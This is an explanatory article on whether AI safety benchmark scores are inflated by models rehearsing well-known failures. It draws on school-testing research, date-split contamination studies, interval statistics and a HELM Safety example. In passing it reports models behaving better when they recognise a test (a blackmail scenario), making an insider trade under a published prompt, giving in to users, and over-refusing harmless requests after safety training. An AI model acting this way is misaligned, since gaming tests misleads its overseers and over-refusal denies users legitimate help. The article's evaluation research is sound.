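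Aithos suggests that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 encountered the prompt in training and developed a narrow blind spot around it. This is plausible because text about the prompt often describes a model making the trade, and a model trained on that text could copy the behavior. Aithos did not check whether the prompt was in either model's training data, and relied instead on both models having training cutoffs after the prompt's publication. If the explanation is right, training on descriptions of a known failure, without training to avoid it, could lower a model's score, contrary to the grid's prediction.

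Scheurer and colleagues may instead have published this prompt because it was unusually effective. Researchers who want to demonstrate a failure often adjust a prompt until it works, so most rewordings will work less well, even on a model that has never seen the original. The same selection for failure makes some new tests hard.

Aithos offers a version of this explanation for older models. Claude Haiku 3 also failed more on the published wording and on versions of similar length, although Aithos thinks the model could not have seen the prompt. Qwen 3 failed at similar rates on the original and on rewordings of about the same length, which also suggests that length and structure mattered more than memorised wording.

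The rival explanation therefore seems more likely, since it can account for both the older and newer models. But exposure may still have made the problem worse in Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model, with the prompt and the papers about it in only one copy's training data, and test both on the same 200 rewordings.

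## What have school examinations shown about rehearsed tests?

Education researchers have studied this problem in schools for almost 40 years. Teachers often know roughly what the next test will contain, officials judge schools by the results, and scores can rise faster than students' knowledge of the subject. Score inflation means much the same here as it does for a safety benchmark, except that *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) is about students' mastery of a subject instead of a model's behaviour.

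The subject became a public controversy in 1987. John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, noticed that the state's students kept scoring above the national average on commercial tests, although the state did poorly on other measures. He surveyed the other states and found that all of them were above average on elementary-school tests. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town from a radio show where all the children are above average (Phelps, 2010, *The Source of Lake Wobegon*).

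### One district and two tests

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) gave third-grade students in a large, poor, unnamed urban district tests that their schools were not preparing them for. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and then switched to another. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 students in 36 schools.

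The district reported scores as grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 was the national average for third-graders at that time of year, and each tenth of a point stood for one month of a ten-month school year. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 in the old test's last year. The median fell to 3.7 in the new test's first year, partly because its scores were based on a more recent and stronger national sample. By 1990, the median had risen to 4.3.

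On the old test, the median school now scored 3.83, about four months lower than in 1986, even though the official results suggested that the schools had recovered. After the researchers adjusted for the different national samples, the median school scored about six months lower on the old test than on the new one, or more than half a school year. The table shows this and the study's other main comparisons, in academic months.

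| Comparison | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Old test in 1990, compared with the same test in 1986 | 4 lower | 4 lower |
| Old test in 1990, compared with the new test (median school) | 6 lower | Less than 1 higher |
| Old test in 1990, compared with the new test (same students) | 7 lower | No difference |
| Researchers' own test, compared with the new test (same students) | 7 lower | 3 lower |
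| Parallel form of the new test, compared with the new test (same students) | 1 lower | 1 lower |

A parallel form has different questions written to the same plan. Students should have scored clearly lower on it if they had learned leaked questions, or if they hadn't tried because it didn't count. They scored almost the same, though only about 135 students took it in each subject, and practice on the first test may have hidden a small drop. In the terms used for AI models, this looks like rehearsal without much contamination. Only replacing the old questions with new ones of the same kind would not have revealed the rehearsal.

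The researchers' own test included open-ended questions, which they expected any student would find harder, so they calibrated it against the district's test in two other districts, one where little depended on test results and one that used a different test. The seven-month gap in mathematics remained after this adjustment.

The evidence on reading is weaker. Students did about as well on the old reading test as on the new one, and scores on the new test had hardly risen since the district adopted it. A real decline in reading since 1986 could explain much of the four-month drop on the old test.

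The gap also varied between schools. In mathematics, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the old test than on the new one, and one scored more than three years lower. The official results were therefore a poor guide to the district's overall level and to which schools taught mathematics best. These were preliminary findings from one grade in one district, but later comparisons covered whole states.

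### State tests and the national test

Researchers often check a state's test results against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples of students take and that schools seldom prepare for. In the early 1990s, Kentucky began to reward and penalise schools according to a new state test. Koretz and Barron (1998) found that fourth-grade reading scores on that test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, a very large gain, while the state's NAEP reading scores did not rise. In mathematics, NAEP scores rose roughly a quarter as much as scores on the state test, so some of the improvement was probably real.

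A gap like this doesn't prove that scores are inflated if the two tests measure different things. In 2001 a panel convened by NAEP's governing board argued that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the tests differ in format, difficulty and other respects. Koretz and Béguin object that the panel treated the design of the state test as the goal. If nobody cares whether students can do mathematics in one particular format, a gain that disappears in another format is inflated. The same objection applies to a developer who dismisses a poor audit result because the audit's prompts don't resemble the benchmark's.

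### Reallocation and coaching

Koretz and Béguin describe a test as a collection of elements, each with two weights. An element's test weight is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes (the partial derivative of the score). Its inference weight is how much the element matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. Preparation can inflate the score when the two sets of weights differ.

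Suppose algebra and statistics matter equally, but algebra makes up 80% of a test. A teacher moves lesson time from statistics to algebra, and mastery of algebra rises by 10 points while mastery of statistics falls by 10. The test score rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6 points, although average mastery of the two subjects has not changed.

Koretz and Béguin call this reallocation, which means shifting teaching towards the material that a test covers. The students have learned more algebra, and the algebra result is accurate. The inflation arises when someone uses the total to describe mathematics as a whole. If the teacher had found the extra time without cutting statistics, overall mastery would have risen by 5 points and the score by 8, so 3 points of the score's rise would have been inflation. Training a model against a well-known failure can likewise produce both real improvement and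 inflation if the model's other behaviour stays the same.

Coaching means teaching details of the test that don't matter to the conclusion drawn from the score. One commercial guide to Massachusetts's tenth-grade exam noted that questions on the Pythagorean theorem usually have whole-number answers, and advised students to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A student who has memorised these can find the longest side of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 6 and 8, but the ratios don't help when the shorter sides are 4 and 5, because the answer is the square root of 41. Coaching therefore inflates the score for the theorem itself as well as the total score.

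Coaching can still teach something. The ratios are correct mathematics, and a student who understands why they work has learned part of the theorem. Explaining an unfamiliar answer format can make a score more accurate if confusion about the format had lowered it. Koretz and Béguin accept that the line between coaching and reallocation is sometimes vague.

Safety training can resemble coaching for an exam. A model that refuses requests because they contain openly sinister words has learned a feature of the prompts. Golchin and Wetter found that refusals fell sharply when they removed such words.

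Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that matching a test to the curriculum is not enough to prevent score inflation. Even if every question comes from the curriculum, teachers can neglect the material the test leaves out. Likewise, a benchmark team can't rule out inflation by showing that every added test belongs in the honesty domain.

Past correlations don't guarantee that a test will keep representing its domain. When little depends on a test, students who do well on one part of a subject usually do well on the rest, so a small sample of questions can represent the whole subject. But students who prepare for the sampled part can improve on it without improving as much on the rest. Two kinds of safety test whose scores have been closely correlated across models may therefore stop being so once developers train hard for one of them.

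### Audit items inside the ordinary test

A separate audit test may cover the wrong grades, use a different scale, or bore students who know that it doesn't count. Koretz and Béguin instead proposed self-monitoring assessments, in which test designers place audit items inside the ordinary exam. Content audit items cover relevant material that the exam usually omits. Style audit items cover the usual material in an unusual form, such as a Pythagorean question whose answer is not a whole number. The exam score is more credible if students do about as well on the audit items as expected, but it may be inflated if they do worse or fall further behind over time.

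It is hard to know what scores to expect on audit items, because they may be harder for everyone. Designers can measure the normal difference in difficulty by including audit items from the exam's first year, before anyone has had a chance to prepare. But at that point they don't yet know which patterns teachers will exploit, and the audit items may themselves become familiar. Rotating several sets of audit items reduces that risk.

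Designers who wait a few years can study old papers and test-preparation books and aim their audit items at the patterns teachers use. But by then nobody knows how large the gap between scores on regular and audit items would have been without preparation. Linking the new items to the old scale doesn't solve this, because preparation may already have made the linking items easier. The link would then count that change as real learning and make the audit items look harder than they are. Linking two versions of a safety benchmark through shared tests can produce the same error.

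Koretz and Béguin suggest two ways around this. Designers can give both kinds of item to students elsewhere who have not prepared for the exam, as long as those students try equally hard and have learned a similar curriculum. Or they can compare schools, assuming that the gap should be larger where inappropriate preparation is more common. Koretz and Barron had done something similar in Kentucky, using new and reused questions. In three of four mathematics comparisons, the new questions were modestly harder, relative to the reused ones, in schools whose scores had risen more. They found no such pattern in reading. The new questions resembled the old ones, so preparation may have helped with both and hidden some of the inflation.

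### The first trials in New York

The first three trials of self-monitoring assessments used New York mathematics tests in three grades to check whether audit items could detect inflation that earlier work had documented. The results were encouraging but mixed. In many cases, the gap in performance between ordinary and audit items was related to factors that earlier research had linked to test preparation, such as school poverty or a student having just missed the "Proficient" mark the year before. Other comparisons found nothing, which may reflect poor audit items as much as an absence of inflation.

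Students may already be prepared for a topic the first time it appears in an exam, so questions on new topics are not necessarily good audit items. Teachers may have taught the topic because it was in the curriculum, or the new questions may share a format with familiar ones. The topic may also be easy. For much the same reason, the grid of four cases separates a safety test's age from the familiarity of its failure mode.

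### Disputes over method and cause

*Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick, 2010), a commentary on the proposal, raised the topics of cheating and computerised adaptive testing. In an adaptive test, a program chooses each student's next question based on their earlier answers. A large and varied pool of questions would make such a test harder to rehearse, though a small or repetitive pool would create security problems of its own. Koretz and Béguin doubted that designers could make a whole exam unpredictable, because it would take too many new questions and make results hard to link from year to year, whereas audit items need only a small part of the exam.

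Phelps disputes the cause of inflation. In Cannell's data, the inflated scores came almost entirely from tests that had no direct legal consequences for students or teachers. School districts often ran these tests, and staff could read the questions beforehand, allow extra time, reuse the same form for years and do the scoring. Phelps concludes that lax security causes inflation, whatever the stakes, and accuses researchers of stretching "high stakes" to include tests whose results were only published in newspapers.

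Phelps also objects that the 1991 study named neither the district nor the tests, which is a fair complaint because outsiders can't check the study against other records. But scores barely dropped when researchers gave a fresh, parallel form of the test, which is evidence against lax security as the main explanation in that district. Leaked questions, extra time or altered answers should have produced a clear drop. Phelps's point about stakes depends partly on how stakes are defined, since a principal who fears bad headlines has a reason to push for higher scores even if no law penalizes low ones.

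Phelps may still be right about many of the districts in Cannell's survey, and lax security and narrow preparation can occur together. The Nonpartisan Education Review, which published Phelps's article, also argues that experiments on coaching show only modest effects. It quotes Koretz's 2020 statement that researchers had learned very little about which predictable patterns offer the most opportunity for inflation. The current edition of the field's standard handbook largely supports Koretz. In it, Ho and Polikoff's *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (2025) accepts that evidence gathered when little depends on a test cannot justify using the test to hold schools accountable. It lists both inflation and cheating among the unintended consequences of that use.

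### Where AI models differ from students

Koretz and Béguin note that everyone in the school system benefits from rising scores, while an audit can only leave the gains unchanged or reduce them. They therefore think audits need either a change in policy or an independent body with no stake in the results. AI developers have much the same reason to avoid audits of their safety scores.

Low motivation is a bigger problem when students take a separate audit test than when models do. In one high-school trial that Koretz and Béguin describe, most students left the difficult written questions blank. Models rarely skip questions out of boredom, but they may behave better when they recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did in the blackmail scenario. If familiar tests are easier to recognise, some of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tests will come from recognition, even if training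 has not changed how the model behaves in real use.

Teaching time is also limited, so reallocating more of it to algebra usually leaves less for other material, and students can get worse at what is neglected. Safety training doesn't have the same limit, because a developer can add examples of one failure without removing any others. The model's other behaviour may then stay the same or improve, although training can also have side effects, such as making the model refuse harmless requests.

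The number of test-takers matters most for the statistics. The New York results covered thousands of students and many schools, whereas AI benchmarks often cover a dozen or so models, several from the same developer. So comparing developers the way Koretz and Béguin compare schools would rarely give a clear answer.

Models are easier to test than students in some ways. Researchers can run a model on the same items many times, and it won't learn from earlier runs if its settings stay fixed. They can also train two copies and have only one rehearse the test. If an old model is still available, they can give it a new test. Koretz and colleagues could give third-graders in 1990 the test from 1986, but they could not go back and see how the 1986 third-graders would have done on the 1990 test.

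## How do you split a domain by test date?

To look for signs of rehearsal, a benchmark team can sort a domain's tests into an older and a newer group and compare a model's average score on each. Most of the work goes into dating the tests properly and judging how much a gap between two small groups can mean.

### The procedure

1. Record two dates for every test: its vintage and the publication date of its failure mode. Set a rule for the publication date in advance, such as the release of the first public dataset of examples, and have someone apply it without seeing any scores.
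2. Choose the date that divides older from newer tests before looking at the results. The release of a new benchmark version is a good choice, because nobody picked it to produce a gap.
3. Run the model on every test with the same grader and settings, then average each group with equal weight per test.
4. Subtract the older group's average from the newer group's. Report this vintage gap with its margin of error and the number of tests in each group.
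5. Regroup the same tests by publication date. Put failures that were widely described before the model's safety training ended in one group and the rest in the other, and compare the averages again.
6. Repeat all of this for models with different training cutoffs, including at least one that developers trained before the failures became well known.

The table sorts four invented honesty tests for a model whose safety training ended in January 2026. It separates older tests from newer ones at January 2025.

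| Test | Vintage | Failure widely described since | Group by vintage | Group by publication date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up sources | 2023 | 2022 | Older | Known |
| One-sided summaries | 2023 | Not yet | Older | Unfamiliar |
| Pushback | March 2026 | 2023 | Newer | Known |
| Misreported tool results | March 2026 | Not yet | Newer | Unfamiliar |

If rehearsal explains the results, the model should do better on Made-up sources and Pushback than on the other two tests, as in the grid of four cases. If it instead does better on both tests from 2026, how the team wrote its newer tests probably matters more than rehearsal.

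Choosing the dividing date after seeing the scores makes it easy to find a meaningless gap. If 25 tests all have different dates, they can be divided in 24 places, and one of those divisions will often produce a large gap by chance. *InteractBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, avoids the choice by moving the dividing year across the whole period and reporting every result. None of the six model configurations shown had a sudden drop in score at any year. That makes it less likely that memorised problems from one period explain the scores, but contamination spread over many years could also produce a gradual curve.

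Test dates may need correcting later, so saving them with the results is useful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a testing framework that stores a before-and-after-cutoff split in every result record and issues a warning if the gap exceeds five percentage points. Anyone who later finds a better date can recalculate the split without running the model again. The five-point threshold is only illustrative, and there is no evidence that it detects exposure.

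A team that doesn't know when safety training ended can use the model's release date as the latest possible end date. Public dates can also be too late, because a developer may have had private access to material before its release.

### Li and Flanigan's study

Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, used a date split to look for contamination in tests of capability. They ran 12 language models on 16 classification datasets released between 2009 and 2023, for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. In 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs, the dataset was released before the model's training data ended, and in the other 56 it was released afterward.

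For each pairing, they checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the dataset's most common answer. They preferred this to average accuracy because a few datasets with very large differences could have dominated an average. The table gives counts calculated from their published accuracy figures, with ties counted as failures.

| Pairings | Beat the baseline with no examples in the prompt | Beat the baseline with a few examples in the prompt |
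|---|---|---|
| Dataset older than the end of training data (136) | 67 (49%) | 91 (67%) |
| Dataset newer than the end of training data (56) | 7 (13%) | 12 (21%) |

The models in Li and Flanigan's study did better on older datasets, the opposite of the pattern that inflates a growing safety benchmark. The patterns differ because the study looked for exposure to the datasets, and a model can only train on a dataset that already exists. But a developer can train against a known failure years before anyone writes a particular test for it. Li and Flanigan's split is therefore closer to step five of the procedure, which groups tests by the failure's publication date, than to a split by vintage.

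Newer datasets might have been harder. To reduce that risk, Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be difficult for language models, including the GSM8K mathematics problems. They also measured how well smaller models did after training on each remaining dataset. Release year explained about 0.1% of the variation in those results, so by this measure difficulty had not risen over time.

But a dataset can be easy to learn from thousands of examples and still be hard for a model that sees only a prompt. Without examples, none of the 12 models beat the baseline on a dataset about legal wills or on one about questions with false assumptions. Those two datasets account for more than a third of the 56 newer pairings. All 56 come from seven datasets, so they provide much less evidence than 56 independent results would.

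Release dates were not fully reliable either. Later GPT-3 models did well on FOMC, a dataset of statements about US monetary policy, although it was released after their training data ended. Its creators had tested GPT-3 models on it before publication, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI may have used data from those experiments in later training.

Li and Flanigan describe the date split as having "high recall, but low precision". It will usually detect contamination that raises scores, but it will also pick up other differences between old and new datasets. They therefore combined it with three more direct methods, such as searching the training data and prompting models to reproduce training examples. Those methods give stronger proof when they find contamination, but they miss much of it. Searching also requires access to the training data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work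 (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) checked ten leading models and found that the training data was undisclosed for all of them.

### Problems that later studies found

The result of a date split can depend on how the questions were written. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 mathematics and physics questions from research papers published over 26 months, then tested eight models with different cutoffs. If the models had memorised the papers, they should have done worse on questions from papers that appeared after their cutoffs, but on average they did about two points better.

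The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from paper abstracts. Three models scored about 4 to 5 points lower on questions from after their cutoffs in one set, and three models scored about 1 to 2 points lower in another. Rewording also removed the clear drop after models' cutoffs that LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, is known for. A language model had rewritten the problems without changing their solutions.

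To see why, Zhang and colleagues used 40 papers known to be in the training data of Olmo 2, an open model. A method for tracing a model's answers to its training data ranked the source paper first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of the questions written by a language model. So a model can have trained on the source of a question and still show no drop after its cutoff. A team building a safety benchmark should therefore also record how it wrote each test. If people wrote the older tests and a language model wrote the newer ones, the vintage gap will partly reflect that change.

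A date split can also suggest contamination where there is none. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave five leading models forecasting questions about events that were settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the outcomes. Yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half, probably because a model knows more about the world close to its cutoff, which makes questions about that period easier.

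Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further information, one model's scores can't separate this effect from memorised answers, however many questions it answers. A comparison model that has not seen the answers can provide that information, which is the purpose of step six. Up-to-date knowledge probably matters less for refusing a harmful request than for forecasting, but safety tests from different years also differ in ways that one model's scores can't reveal.

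*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's success rate on periods it might have seen in training with its rate on later periods. The difference was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 8.5. The paper doesn't treat 8.5 points as an upper limit on the effect of contamination, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and possibly in difficulty.

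*What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) used a stronger design to look for benchmark leaks in a language model. It compared how results changed around the release dates of several benchmarks, allowing for differences between items and between years. The model's accuracy did not improve after a benchmark's release, and on one group of items it fell by about one point. A search of sampled web text found little overlap with the items, but the sample was too sparse to rule out leaks.

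Researchers have also used date splits to validate other methods. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduces a contamination score and tests it on benchmarks that publish a new edition each year. For six models, the median score was 5 to 15 percentage points lower for editions released after the model's cutoff. This is encouraging, but the editions may differ in other ways that affect the score, and Fu and colleagues found that such differences between seen and unseen material can easily make detection methods fail.

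### How precise is the vintage gap?

In the earlier example, a model averages 60 on ten older tests and 92 on 15 newer ones, so its vintage gap is 32 points. Suppose results within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a measure of how widely they spread around the group's average. The standard error of the gap is

20 × √(1/10 + 1/15) ≈ 8.2

For 25 tests in two groups, the 95% interval extends about 2.07 standard errors, or 17 points, on each side, so it runs from 15 to 49. If the team had written 25 other tests of the same kinds, it would probably still have found a gap, though perhaps a much smaller or larger one.

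A gap of 12 points would have an interval from −5 to 29. The model could be doing slightly worse on newer tests, or better by almost as much as in the original example. A team that reported "no evidence of rehearsal" would be technically right, but readers might take that as reassurance.

Zhang and Stadie guard against this by reporting the smallest effect each comparison could reliably have detected. They set that threshold at 2.8 standard errors, which would be 23 points here. A team would need about 44 tests in each group to detect a true gap of 12 points just as reliably.

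With 200 items in each older test and 40 in each newer one, as before, counting items instead of tests shrinks the margin of error to about 3 points, so a 12-point gap appears conclusive. This calculation treats every item as independent.

But items in the same test are not independent. They share a failure mode, a format and usually a grader, so a model that gives in to one user in Pushback will probably give in to many others. Adding 1,000 more Pushback conversations would therefore reveal almost nothing about the failures that the other newer tests cover.

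*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) illustrates the same mistake with 20 simulated tasks, each run 100 times. If an analyst treats the 2,000 runs as separate tasks, the standard error keeps shrinking as runs are added, when it should level off because there are still only 20 tasks.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between the results of related items. A cluster counts as one observation if all its items give the same result, and each item counts separately if their results are unrelated. Safety tests will usually fall between these two cases, and averaging the items' results within each test first is a simple way to avoid claiming too much precision.

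The ±17 interval is still approximate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas can be unreliable with small samples. In its simulations of clustered questions, only a Bayesian method designed for clusters gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

The two groups' scores may also differ in spread. When a group of tests averages 92, its scores are often bunched near the top of the scale. If the newer group's standard deviation were 5 instead of 20, the interval would be about ±14. These calculations can't correct for a biased choice of tests, such as keeping only those that a particular model failed.

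### Adding an earlier model

A 32-point gap could arise because the newer tests are easier for every model. A model trained before the failures became well known can help check this. If it scores 55 on the older tests and 58 on the newer ones, that would suggest that easier tests explain only about 3 of the 32 points.

| Model | Older tests | Newer tests | Vintage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 55 | 58 | 3 |
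| Later | 60 | 92 | 32 |
| Change | +5 | +34 | +29 |

The earlier model scored about the same on both groups, so 29 points of the 32-point gap appeared between that model and the later one. Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences.

The comparison can also be more precise than the gap for one model. Both models take the same 25 tests, so a test that is hard for both has less influence on the result. If the change from one model to the next has a standard deviation of 15 points across tests, the estimate is 29 ± 13. But if the models tend to struggle with different tests, the changes will vary more, and the comparison may be less precise than one model's gap.

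In Li and Flanigan's results, GPT-3's average accuracy without examples in the prompt rose from 61% for davinci-001 to 72% for davinci-002 on nine datasets released before 2021. On seven datasets released since then, it fell from 46% to 41%. The vintage gap (newer minus older) went from about −15 points to −31. Based on their published figures, the margin of error is about 16 points for davinci-002's gap, but only 11 for the change in the gap between models.

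Li and Flanigan see this as evidence that davinci-002 had trained on material related to the older datasets, because a general improvement in following instructions should have helped with the newer datasets too. But the older datasets were already public when OpenAI collected the training data for davinci-001, so the dates alone don't explain why the gap widened. Li and Flanigan suspect that data collected from users may have contributed to the later GPT-3 models' results.

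For the difference of 29 points to measure the effect of preparing for known failures, the later model must otherwise have improved by the same amount on both groups. That assumption can fail in several ways:

- The newer tests may require more skill, such as using tools or following a long conversation. A more capable model would then gain more on them without rehearsal, and 29 would be too high.
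- The older tests may be close to their maximum score, which leaves little room for improvement and also makes the estimate too high. This isn't a problem at 55 and 60.
- The earlier model may already have trained against some of the failures, which would make the estimate too low.
- Training against the known failures may have improved results on the older tests as well. Subtracting that improvement would hide part of the effect.

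Zhang and Stadie show how much the estimate depends on the comparison model. They first compared an open Qwen model with GPT-5 because the two had similar patterns of results on questions that neither could have memorised. The adjusted gap was not significantly positive. Replacing GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the estimate, as they had expected. In the same way, a safety team could look for an earlier model whose strengths and weaknesses resemble the later model's on tests unrelated to the known failures.

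Testing several models is a stricter check, because any effect of the training cutoff should appear at a different date for each one. Zhang and Stadie used 1,055 dated problems from LiveCodeBench to compare GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with models whose cutoffs were in 2025. GPT-4o's relative performance dropped by 9 points at its cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither model had a significant drop at any other date tested. A gradual change in difficulty would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

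Safety researchers could apply the same idea to failures that became well known in different years. If rehearsal matters, scores on each failure should rise in the first models trained after it was published, while scores on failures that are still obscure should rise less. Even if scores follow this pattern, the improvement on the known failures may be real.

### HELM Safety as an example

HELM Safety's five tests are BBQ (2021), AnthropicRedTeam (2022), XSTest (2023), SimpleSafetyTests (2023), and HarmBench (2024). Dividing them at the start of 2023 gives two older tests and three newer ones. The table applies that split to the scores the Future of Life Institute collected in November 2025, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

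| Model | Two older tests | Three newer tests | Vintage gap | Gap without HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.0 | 98.3 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.5 | 96.0 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.5 | 87.3 | −8.2 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0 | 87.0 | −11.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.5 | 80.0 | −16.5 | 0.0 |
| Grok-4 | 95.0 | 76.3 | −18.7 | −0.5 |

Five of the six models did worse on the newer tests, which lowered their scores. But HarmBench accounts for nearly all of this. Without it, no gap is larger than 2.5 points.

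HarmBench's age may have little to do with its low scores. Kaiyom and colleagues called it the most difficult of the five tests when they launched HELM Safety. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes R1's poor result on HarmBench to questions about intellectual property, so R1's score gap between older and newer tests may mostly reflect how it handles copyright. Age could still contribute to the gap, because *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that older benchmarks tend to be closer to saturation, which would raise scores on BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam.

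Five tests are too few for a useful margin of error. For Grok-4, the method in the worked example gives −19 ± 75 points, and a 75-point margin is larger than many differences anyone would want to detect. There are also only ten ways to divide five tests into groups of two and three, so the three newer tests would have the three lowest scores by chance one time in ten. Even that extreme a result could not meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

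Moving the dividing date changes the result too. Grok-4's gap would be −13 if only BBQ counted as older, and −55 if only HarmBench counted as newer.

Stanford AIMS Lab's public pages for *HarmBench*, *XSTest*, *SimpleSafetyTests*, *Anthropic Red Team* and *BBQ* have more detailed data, covering 2,944 items with responses from 81 models. Treating those items as independent would shrink Grok-4's margin of error from 75 points to about 3, but the items would still come from only five tests.

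Step five isn't possible here because all five tests belong in the group of known failures, which leaves no tests to compare them with. Researchers had widely described social bias, harmful requests and excessive refusal before the six models in the table came out in 2025.

Comparing GPT-5 with an earlier model doesn't help much either. HELM's scores for GPT-4o, taken from *DeepSeek-R1* and Kaiyom and colleagues' launch post, average 97.1 on the two older tests and 92.9 on the three newer ones, a gap of −4.2 points compared with +0.3 for GPT-5. We would expect a change in this direction from rehearsal, but the 4.5-point difference comes entirely from HarmBench, where the score rose from 82.9 to 98.

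That comparison has serious weaknesses. DeepSeek ran HarmBench on the same version of GPT-4o and got 72.7, about ten points below HELM's figure. In HELM's first release, GPT-4o was also one of the two judges that graded its own replies. The comparison needs a model that wasn't prepared for HarmBench's harms, and GPT-4o doesn't qualify because many of them were already well known when OpenAI trained it.

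Researchers could do a better study by regrouping the item-level data by failure mode. HarmBench's subject categories would be a starting point, and some other tests also cover several kinds of harm. Researchers would need to date each failure mode without looking at the scores, then check whether results improved in models trained after that date. They would still need tests of less familiar failures from outside HELM Safety, which has too few to form a comparison group.

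## What else could explain a gap between older and newer tests?

A model can score higher on newer tests for reasons other than rehearsal. In the worked example, a later model scored 60 on the older tests and 92 on the newer ones, while an earlier model scored 55 and 58. Comparing the two models rules out anything that would have helped both equally. Several other explanations remain, and each needs a separate check.

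### The training may have worked

Training may have fixed the failure that a test measures. If a model does well on Pushback because it no longer gives in to users, its Pushback score is accurate. The domain score can still mislead readers about how the model does on other aspects of honesty.

Someone who has not seen the training data can check this by writing tests of the same failure in different settings and keeping them private. For Pushback, a colleague might dispute a correct figure by email, or a second AI agent might reject correct code. A model that has stopped giving in should do about as well on these tests as on Pushback, while a model that learned only the template should do worse. Rewording old items, as Aithos did with the insider-trading prompt, takes less work but leaves the setting unchanged.

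The result will often fall in between. Suppose the later model scores 80 on the private tests and the earlier model scores 55, a 25-point improvement. The improvement on the newer public tests was 34 points, so roughly three-quarters of it carried over to new settings. Without the earlier model's score, nobody could tell whether the drop from 92 to 80 came from rehearsal or from harder tests.

### Unequal difficulty and faulty tests

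Running an unprepared earlier model is also the main way to check whether the older and newer tests differ in difficulty. This check works less well when the older tests contain faulty items that reject good answers. Those faults lower a strong model's score more than a weak model's, because the weak model would have failed many of those items anyway.

Such faults can be common even in a carefully reviewed benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 software problems from a set of 500 that experts had already screened. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the scoring program required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the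 problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, it checked for features that the description left out.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, all of which o3 often failed. Even if the other 362 problems had no faults, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

The equivalent fault in a safety test is a grading rule that marks a reasonable reply as unsafe. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports major faults in 12 of the 44 tasks in a safety benchmark for AI agents. Automated audits may miss many faults, though. The same audit found major faults in only 21 of 500 SWE-bench problems, while OpenAI's engineers found them in about 82 problems in what appears to be the same set.

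The most direct check is for experts to review the items that strong models fail, in both the older and newer groups. Statistics can help them decide where to look. If an item works properly, models that do well on the rest of the test should pass it more often than models that do badly. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) flags items that don't fit this pattern. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) develops a related method and applies it to 114 models and seven benchmarks. Of the 200 items the method ranked as most suspicious, 95% had wrong answer keys, according to reference labels from an AI model.

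If a safety benchmark consists mostly of harmful requests, this kind of screening may wrongly flag as faulty a harmless prompt that the model should answer, because the models that refuse most will fail it.

Faulty items can also reveal contamination, because a model that has seen the answer key is more likely to agree with the key's mistakes. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' replies) agreed with wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. They could not tell whether its developer had accidentally trained it on the benchmark or tuned it too closely to similar benchmarks. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included details it needed to pass that came from the software's release notes.

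Faulty questions and contamination can push scores in opposite directions. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that models tended to do better on questions that had appeared online and worse on badly written ones. An older group of tests may have both problems, so a small gap doesn't rule out either one.

### Answer format and grading

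Benchmark teams have changed how they ask questions as well as what they ask about. If a domain's older tests are multiple choice and its newer ones use free text, the change in format alone could create a gap.

Gringras (2026) measured this effect in *Safety Under Scaffolding* by giving five leading models the same items in both formats. On 70 items about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the share of safe answers was 33.7% in multiple choice and 53.3% in free text. This may be because the multiple-choice version lists the flattering answer as an option.

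| Model | Multiple choice, % safe | Free text, % safe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 | +2.9 |
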